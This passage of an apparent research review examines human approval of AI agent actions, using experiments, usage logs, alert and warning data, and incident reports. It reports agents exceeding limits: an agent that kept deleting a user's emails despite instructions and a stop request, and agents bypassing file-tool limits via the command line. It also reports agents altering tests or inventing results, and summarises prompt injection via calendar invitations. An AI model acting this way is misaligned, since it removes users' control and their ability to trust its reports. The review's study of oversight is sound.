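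Buçinca and colleagues say that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings only partly support this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more difficult to use for the task, and their trust and their wish to use the system fell too little to rule out chance. Stronger evidence comes from a correlation between liking and trusting the system more and doing worse when its suggestions were wrong. This could also arise because people who notice an AI's mistakes come to like it less.

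The benefit also varied between people. When the suggestion was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking got the whole swap right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Among the others, the figures were 6% with forcing and 3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Later results have been mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of question on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in one of its steps. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

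People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. That difference was statistically reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Mental effort and rejections of good plans did not differ reliably either. People rated the "what if" question as more helpful, so perceived helpfulness, like confidence in the browser study, was a poor guide to a step's effect.

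A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues adjusts for differences between people and tasks. As printed, it gives people who answered the question about assumptions less than half the control group's odds of judging a plan correctly. But it ranks all four groups in the opposite order to the raw figures, and it also reverses the effect of planting an error. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the question about assumptions even over no question. Until someone checks this, the study is weak evidence either way.

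*Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse. Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect reviewers either. All the doctors in the dermatology experiment did so, and some still gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

When a write is small, a user who reads the client's email and decides on "Thursday at 7 p.m." before seeing the proposal has already done most of the work the application was supposed to save. It might be enough to ask the user for one detail where a mistake would matter, such as the day of an event with guests. The program could then compare the answer with its proposal and point out any mismatch, so the user wouldn't have to notice it. None of these experiments tested that design.

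### Reasons for the few decisions that need them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want products to build in this kind of effort. They argue that supervising AI systems gradually weakens the attention and skill that supervision requires. Their suggestions for countering this include having people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation and, at high-stakes moments, asking them "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or what evidence would change their mind.

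This position paper supports these measures with arguments and earlier research but does not test them. The closest evidence is the experiment with students, in which written reasons raised the catch rate but took too long to be worthwhile for tags.

Mitchell and colleagues describe expert attention as scarce and do not ask people to justify every approval. They also recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do alone and reviewing related actions together. Asking for a justification every time would probably defeat the purpose, because someone who has to explain 50 tags will soon have a stock answer. That person could then give the same answer for the one event where the question mattered, much as habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings.

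The question's wording also matters. People asked "Why are you approving this?" may just repeat the proposal's own justification, as some of the students did. Asking what the approval assumes at least directs them to something they can check. For the dinner, they might answer that "Thursday" means this week. The result from Ghosh and colleagues gives some support for asking about assumptions rather than asking a "what if" question, but doesn't clearly show that it is better than asking nothing.

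### Planting errors on purpose

Airports test more directly whether people are paying attention. Some X-ray machines add an image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. This method, called threat image projection, measures how many planted threats a screener finds. It also makes threats less rare, and laboratory evidence supports doing so. Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. They also found that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep looking carefully when targets became rare again.

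Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee agents. Their "canaries" are tasks with known answers that a company inserts into the normal workflow. A poor result could lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They do not test the idea.

Researchers have often planted errors among AI proposals to measure how many reviewers catch, including in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The closest evidence on whether planted errors also keep reviewers attentive comes from the study of silent defects in code, where programmers did better in the second round, after seeing their first results. But everyone received that feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice. A proper test, which none of the experiments described so far ran, would give planted errors and feedback to only half of the reviewers and compare how many genuine errors each half caught.

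Such a test should also measure how many good proposals reviewers reject, because the signal detection model suggests that planting errors could increase that number. Take the earlier example, in which 1% of proposals are wrong and missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting a good proposal. A careful reviewer catches 58% of the errors and rejects 3.6% of the good proposals. Adding about four planted errors to every 100 real proposals raises the share that are wrong to 5%. If the reviewer treats planted and real errors alike, the catch rate rises to 85%, but the share of good proposals rejected rises to 16.5%. The reviewer then rejects about 48 more good proposals for each additional real error caught, which does more harm than good when missing an error is only 20 times as bad.

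Planted errors could do more harm than good for someone who already reviews carefully. They make sense for people who have stopped checking or who underestimate the harm a mistake would do, which may describe many of Anthropic's testers.

Planted errors are also more useful for evaluating a review screen than for evaluating an individual reviewer. If a user reviews 20 proposals a day and one in 100 is planted, it takes 250 days to collect 50 answers, and even then the user's catch rate can be estimated only to within about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 such users, five days are enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about three points. A company could use that average to compare two versions of a confirmation card.

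The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones. Users might catch every planted dinner at 3 a.m. and still approve a real proposal to file a client's monthly update as a newsletter. The program must also never carry out a planted proposal, and it should reveal the test as soon as the user answers. Otherwise, a user who accepts a planted "Friday" for a Thursday dinner may remember the wrong day and miss the dinner, even though the calendar is right.

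## What usage records show

Software in everyday use can record the decisions people make on their own work, with real files and accounts at stake. But nobody planted known errors in that work, so a log usually shows which changes people accepted but not which of those changes were wrong.

### Approvals in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% and took this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Refusals had fallen from 70 to 30 per 1,000 prompts. This may be because people were reading less, because the agent proposed fewer commands that they objected to, or because the mix of users changed. Anthropic doesn't say which users or months either figure covers.

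Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic infers that they scrutinize plans more often, but the rate could also be high because a plan contains many decisions and a user can reject it over any one of them. A user who has an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step would reject about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without reading any more carefully. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change.

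Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing commands in Bash, a program that runs typed commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can then run any script it writes. If these are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. 62% of users had either switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

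These settings are better evidence that people find the prompts tiresome than the approval rate is, because writing a rule takes deliberate effort. They also change what the approval rate measures, because sessions without prompts are not counted and standing rules mostly remove prompts that the user would have approved. The 97% therefore covers only the remaining prompts, answered by people who had not switched them off.

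Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also stopped it more often. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, as reported by The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of work steps to 9%. Some users may have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

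### What an approval rate leaves open

An approval rate is a weaker guide to the catch rate when errors are rarer. If 5 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, refusing all five instead of none lowers the approval rate by half a percentage point. That is less than the four-point change in Claude Code's reported rate between March and August. At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 prompts in 1,000, and those 30 could include all five dangerous commands or none.

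When errors are common, the approval rate limits how high the catch rate can be, because people can't catch more errors than the number of proposals they refuse or edit. If they refuse or edit a share r of all proposals, and a share w is wrong, the catch rate is at most r/w. In a mail application where 5% of proposals are wrong and users refuse or edit 3%, they catch at most 60% of the errors. If only 0.5% are wrong, r/w is above 100%, so the approval rate doesn't limit the catch rate.

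In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read permission requests carefully, but the approval rate can't show whether they do.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also published figures on harm caused by agents. They cover sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

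Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic let users choose between the two modes instead of assigning sessions at random. Someone about to change a production database may choose manual approval because the work is risky, and such sessions would contain more serious harm in either mode. The comparison may also be biased in the other direction, because auto mode lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to do damage.

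Counting only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when the two are equally safe. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 24 did serious harm, and that the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if a blocked attempt were enough to trigger a flag, because it blocks actions that manual mode would put to the user. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag. It also doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

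Some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without anyone being asked to approve them. In manual mode, a broad rule allowing Python lets scripts run without a prompt, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. The gap may therefore come partly from the rules people set rather than from how they answer prompts.

Anthropic's experiment on 1,053 testers found a difference in the same direction, which makes this result more believable, but the size of the difference reported here could be quite wrong. A better test would randomly choose which accounts start in auto mode, then count serious harm in all their sessions, including those that weren't flagged. Anthropic could have run this test when it changed the default in August, by switching a random selection of accounts a few weeks before the others.

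### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have much older records of how people answer prompts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn of an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert.

Doctors have overridden computer alerts at high rates for about 20 years. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. More recently, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

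In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors went back to the patients' records and judged whether each override had been appropriate. Poly and colleagues give these ranges:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

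Judges within a study usually agreed with each other, but the studies used different criteria, which probably explains some of the spread.

Override rates can be misleading because they don't separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. In one of the reviewed studies, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors treating outpatients overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 60.2% of interaction alerts, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the interaction overrides. Doctors therefore wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 53 of every 100 interaction alerts.

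Clinicians can reasonably override nearly all alerts if almost none are useful. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and considered only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share is probably higher for alerts in general. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review, warns against assuming that an override shows fatigue or inattention, because the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may know of an exception.

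Some records do show a pattern that looks like fatigue. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer of these alerts overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5%. Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

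But overriding can also cause repeated alerts, because a doctor who overrides one and later renews the prescription may see it again. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert, and suggests this may be harmless because some alerts were for refills of a drug the patient already tolerated. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes a more worrying process, in which false alarms make overriding a habit, so clinicians overlook the alerts that matter. Hospitals could start to separate these explanations by looking only at the first alert for each patient and drug, and checking whether doctors who have already seen many other alerts override it more often.

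### Browser warnings

Browser records show that people do not ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million warnings. These included warnings about malware, phishing (the use of fake sites to steal passwords) and SSL, which appear when the browser can't verify that a connection is secure.

| Warning | Share of warnings that users clicked through |
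|---|---|
| Malware and phishing, Firefox | About 10% |
| Malware and phishing, Chrome | About 25% |
| SSL, Firefox | About 33% |
| SSL, Chrome | 70.2% |

Bitdefender quotes the passage of the paper that contains the last figure, in which Akhawe and Felt conclude that a warning's design can have a tremendous effect on what people do. The Firefox SSL warning took more work to get past because continuing opened a second dialog. The two browsers also had different users, who may have visited different sites, so the design may not explain the whole 37-point gap.

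A visitor who knows a site may be right to click through its SSL warning, because a badly configured certificate can trigger one when nobody is attacking the connection. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average, and that their browsing history affected whether they heeded them. The records can't show how many of the people who turned back avoided a real danger. They do show that most people will stop for some warnings in ordinary use, which makes it hard to argue that confirmation never works.

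### Login requests nobody asked for

Many companies have employees use their phone to confirm a login after entering a password. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger the same request, hoping the employee will approve it. The right answer to these requests is known, since nobody should approve a login they did not start.

Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 attempts to do this, recorded by Cisco's login service, Duo, between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most who accepted had received one to five requests, and only a few had received 20 to 50, so wearing people down with dozens of requests explains few of the acceptances. Habit may explain more, because employees approve their own logins every day. Attackers also sent many of the requests during the morning peak, when people were logging in anyway.

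The other 95% include both refusals and requests that expired after 60 seconds without a response. Lack of response was the most common reason for failure. Some of these users may have spotted the attack and ignored the request, and others may have been away from their phones. The 5% could also be too low, because the dataset contains only attacks that somebody identified, and a fraudulent login that a user approves looks much like an ordinary one.

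Attackers can do a lot of damage even when few users accept their requests. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that in Microsoft's studies about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. If an attacker with the passwords of 100 such users sent each of them one such request, and they responded independently, the chance that at least one would accept is 63%. In a quarter of the security incidents that Cisco Talos responded to in early 2024, the underlying cause was a user accepting a fraudulent request.

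CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, addresses the problem with number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the user has to type into the phone. Someone who did not start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by accident. Weinert says that number matching, together with details of where the login came from, eliminated these attacks in live customer environments. Microsoft sells the product and he gives no figures, but the mechanism is a good reason to expect a large effect.

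The clearest clue in these attacks is that the request arrives when the user has not asked for anything. An agent's proposals lack this clue because a dangerous command usually appears during a task the user started, when they expect a prompt.

### Teaching assistants and suggested feedback

The records most like a mail application's come from people who accept, edit and dismiss suggestions as part of their job. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied 11 teaching assistants on an economics course at the University of Michigan. Their software, FeedbackWriter, used GPT-4o to judge whether an essay met each of about 35 criteria, highlight the relevant sentences and draft a comment. The assistants could change a judgment with one click. The comment boxes started empty, so a drafted comment reached the student only if an assistant inserted it.

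The logs cover 703 essays. Assistants kept 21,523 of the model's judgments (88.7%) and corrected 2,747 (11.3%). They wrote 6,121 comments, of which 3,141 (51.3%) began as AI suggestions and 1,348 as standard comments from earlier years. They edited 806 of these suggested and standard comments (about 18%) after inserting them.

Someone had to choose each inserted comment, but a judgment counts as kept even if the assistant never looked at it. Lu and colleagues cite the 88.7% as evidence that the model's judgments were accurate, but it supports that conclusion only if the assistants were checking them.

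A separate test, in which an expert assessed 60 of the essays by hand, gives an estimate of how many errors the assistants missed. The model agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgments, so if the expert was right, the model was wrong about 15.4% of the time. The assistants corrected 11.3% of judgments, so by the r/w limit they caught at most 73% of the errors. The paper's average of 2.83 corrections per essay implies only about 1,990 corrections in total, which would lower the limit to about 52%. With either figure, at least a quarter of the model's errors seem to have got through. However, some criteria were open to interpretation, so an assistant who disagreed with the expert was not necessarily careless.

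Corrections fell from 4.74 per first draft in the course's first assignment to 0.67 in the second. The assistants swapped conditions between assignments, so a different group had the AI suggestions the second time, and the drop can't be explained by the same people getting tired. Within each assignment, the rate hardly changed between first and final drafts. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which would have made the model's judgments more accurate. They could test this by reporting accuracy separately for each assignment, since the expert's sample included 30 essays from each, but they give only a combined figure.

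The assistants moved the model's highlights only 11 times. In interviews, they said the highlights only helped them find the evidence, while the judgments affected students' scores. A low edit rate may therefore mean that a field doesn't matter to the user. For example, people might leave the end time of a proposed dinner uncorrected even when it's wrong.

Reviewing the suggestions did not save the assistants any time, but students who received the resulting feedback improved their drafts more than students who received feedback written without AI. The comparison was randomized, though the researchers scored the drafts with the same AI method that had produced the suggestions. A confirmation step can be worthwhile for the quality of the result even when it saves no time.

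### What to log instead

A company that wants to know whether people are catching errors needs more than a count of acceptances. Four further records would help, each with its own weakness:

- Later reversals reveal accepted mistakes that someone noticed. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions from 707 repositories, labels the points at which users correct the agent, report a failure, or refuse or undo its work. For a catch rate, refusing and undoing have to be separate entries, because one comes before the change takes effect and the other after. A reversal can also have an innocent cause, such as a client who moves the dinner again.
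- Edits before acceptance show that the user noticed something, and which field it was in. The log should keep the old and new values, so that someone can tell a corrected day from a reworded title.
- Time per decision can rule out careful reading but can't prove it. In *DuoLungo* (2026), which used login records from 2,559 people at a university, approving a request on a phone took nearly 8 seconds on average. Some of that time may have gone on finding the phone. An approval half a second after a long command appears is more informative, so the log should keep every time and not just the average.
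- Results on known errors, whether planted or identified afterwards as in the hospital studies, measure the catch rate directly.

The log should also include actions that ran under a standing rule. Otherwise a user who allows everything disappears from the figures.

The simplest way to find real errors is to judge a random sample of accepted proposals. Suppose that users accept 970 of 1,000 proposals, and that 20 of the 30 they refused or edited were wrong. If a check of 200 accepted proposals finds four errors, there are probably about 19 among all 970, so users caught about 51% of the errors. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 79%. If every count were ten times as large, including a sample of 2,000, the range would narrow to between about 43% and 59%.

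In a mail application, someone would have to read private email to do such a check. The application could instead show users a few of the changes they accepted last week, next to the emails those changes were based on, and ask whether each change was right.

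## Incident reports and interviews

Usage logs count decisions but rarely show how a particular mistake happened. People who have lost files or email to an agent often describe what they asked for, what the screen showed and what happened next. Their accounts help explain how failures happen, but they don't show how common those failures are.

### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" means letting an agent run everything without asking.) Of these reports, 205 were GitHub issues. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the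 user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any harm from it. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. One report can have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the program around it in 218, and the user's review in 105.

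In 80 of those 105 reports, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Six reports belong to both groups. Both groups provide little evidence about how carefully people read prompts, because users in the first saw no prompt and those in the second saw one that gave them little to judge. The analysis has no category for users who approved a clear prompt without reading it, which is the failure that experiments on approval fatigue try to measure.

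The reports do include examples of uninformative approval prompts. In one, a user asks Codex to replace a single word in a file. The approval prompt shows a script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result, when only one line will change. A short command can also do much more than the prompt shows. Running a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

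In another case, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If it had turned back on after the cleanup, Cursor might have asked the user before the later deletion.

None of this gives a failure rate, because public reports don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but Claude Code may have had more users, or more users who file issues on GitHub. People also have little reason to report a bad command that they refused, so such a collection includes hardly any cases in which a confirmation step worked.

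Harm that nobody notices is also missing from the reports. Where the reports show when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, in cases reported by security researchers. The share of harm noticed late or never is probably higher outside this collection.

Comparing the reports with usage records can also mislead. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and, as noted earlier, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts switched off. The similarity of these figures does not show that switching prompts off adds no risk, because they cover different products and periods, and many of the reports describe flaws rather than accidents.

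### The inbox that an agent began to clear

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on X how an agent had started clearing her email inbox without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage mail and calendars. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to her computer and shut down its processes.

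Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She thinks her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the program replaces older parts of a long session with a summary because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. She believes the summary left out her instruction, which was in the older text.

Yue's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The agent later wrote that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which seems to contradict her explanation. But Yue had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the answer doesn't show whether the model still had it during the deletion. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which the model ignored an instruction and 28 in which it lost one through compaction. A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction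 had removed.

The story also grew as people retold it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes a conference speaker who said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. But the agent told her it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for a while, so the lasting damage may have been small.

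Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only to read her mail and return a list. If the program had let it read mail but not delete it, losing the instruction could at worst have produced a bad list. That limit would have worked on an inbox of any size, whereas a written instruction that works on a small inbox can fail on a large one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses the incident to make the same distinction between an instruction in ordinary language and an enforced limit.

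Afterwards, the agent wrote Yue's rule into a memory file, whose contents effectively survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the model can still ignore it. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command. If they were right, the program had an enforced control, but it helped only users who knew the exact word, and only after the deletions had begun.

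A gate in the program can also fail if it covers only some of the ways the agent can perform an action. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could get around limits on its file tools by using the command line, for example to read a file that the program had refused to open. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The developer couldn't tell whether Codex had found an acceptable alternative or got around the refusal. In a mail application, blocking deletions would give little protection if the agent could still create a filter that deletes messages.

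### Text from strangers in the calendar

In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that prompt injections in emails and calendar invitations could steer Gemini-based assistants when users asked about their messages or events. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025), reports 14 attack scenarios. The effects could reach beyond the calendar, for instance to home appliances. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical.

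They told Google in February 2025. By June, according to Information Security Buzz, Google had strengthened confirmations for sensitive actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* says risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event, may trigger a confirmation request. In its example, a user asks Gemini to delete everything on Saturday, and Gemini lists the events it found and asks the user to confirm.

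The researchers then lowered their risk ratings to between very low and medium. The reduction can't be attributed to confirmation alone, because Google (2025) also describes other defences, including classifiers that look for planted instructions and the removal of suspicious links. The ratings are also the researchers' judgements, not counts of successful attacks. In a later post, Google says such attacks aren't a problem that can be solved once and then left.

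Confirmation should help most when the user isn't expecting a change. Someone who asks "What's on today?" has reason to be suspicious if the next screen offers to delete an event, like an employee who receives a login request they didn't start. If the user has asked the assistant to tidy up the calendar, a planted deletion is harder to spot among the expected ones. In both cases, the program has to decide when to ask for confirmation, because a model steered by a malicious invitation may not ask.

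### What developers choose to check

Two interview studies asked people who use coding agents how they supervise them. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents daily. Twelve also worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The team behind *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, 14 of them daily users, and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered its questions about permissions could choose several answers:

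| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Take more care over requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges | 76.6% |
| Take more care over unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Check which file a request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

They also consider where the agent is working. Most (82.2%) were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. More than half (58.9%) said they would never let an agent access email or other personal information, so presumably many would refuse to use the mail application.

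The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their supervision before the agent started. They set limits, agreed on a plan and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly, and concentrated on reviewing the result. In the later survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. The two studies asked different people about different tools a year apart, so the difference does not necessarily mean that developers now watch agents more closely.

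The interviewed developers used several shortcuts when reviewing results. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests, or skimmed the agent's summaries and the names of the functions it had written. They also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt safer when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

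How closely the developers checked code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues relied on that developer to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype needed only for a demonstration.

### Habit, deadlines and trust

One practitioner in the 2026 interviews worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that if they had three hours to deliver some work, they would generate the code without reading it, test it and release it. A third said having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

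*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. Software should therefore not assume that someone who keeps clicking "allow" wants it to make the same decision for them in future.

In the survey, 31.8% said they supervise an agent less closely once it has proved reliable, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. An application can't tell from 30 accepted tags which of these reasons applies. It could ask once, separately from the ordinary prompts, whether the user wants that client's messages tagged automatically, so that anyone who agrees has at least made a decision about the rule.

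Skipping checks out of habit and skipping them because of a deadline also need different remedies. A new layout may help someone who has stopped noticing the prompts, but a person in a hurry already knows they are skipping the check and needs a better time to do it. A mail application can hold its proposals until the evening, but an agent that needs an answer to continue holds up the work when its user has the least time.

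Both studies rely on what people say about themselves. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully. Among survey respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The survey recruited partly through Reddit, LinkedIn and professional contacts, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users, most of whom worked at well-resourced companies, and ordinary users may supervise agents differently.

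### When skipping a check can be reasonable

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", because nobody can follow everything a fast and complex system does. The researchers disagreed at first, with one seeing the habits as risky shortcuts and another seeing them as ways of coping. Which description fits depends largely on what happens after the developer skips the check.

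Suppose that 5% of an agent's changes are wrong and that each wrong change wastes eight hours if released. Reading a change takes five minutes and catches half of the errors, so it is worth doing because it saves an average of 12 minutes per change. Now suppose that later tests catch 90% of the errors and that reversing a change takes five minutes. The average loss from a wrong change falls from 480 minutes to 52.5, and reading saves only about 1.3 minutes per change, so the developer is right to skip it. If the tests catch only half of the errors, reading saves about six minutes and is barely worth doing.

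This calculation assumes that the tests catch the same share of errors whether or not someone has read the code. But tests and readers may miss the same mistakes, as often happened with the silent defects in the earlier experiment. Some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describe agents that changed a test to make it pass or invented the results. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was willing to stop reading the code altogether, but only if people took full responsibility for the tests.

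Developers may also be wrong about what they can recover. Among reports of damaged files that show whether recovery was possible, recovery was easy in 31%, took considerable effort in 29% and was partly or wholly impossible in 40%. People are probably more likely to report permanent losses, so these shares don't apply to agents' mistakes in general. Some users lost work that they hadn't yet saved in version control. In 42% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, the damage reached beyond the project, where version control usually doesn't help. An agent may also be able to delete the version history.

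Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. This turns direct actions into proposals, which the user accepts in bulk at the end of the session. The user must approve access to sensitive files beforehand, because disclosing a password cannot be undone. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, agents treated the changes as part of the task, so catching them depends on the user's final review. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

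A mailbox has no test suite, so a wrong date for the dinner with the client may go unnoticed until only one of them turns up at the restaurant.
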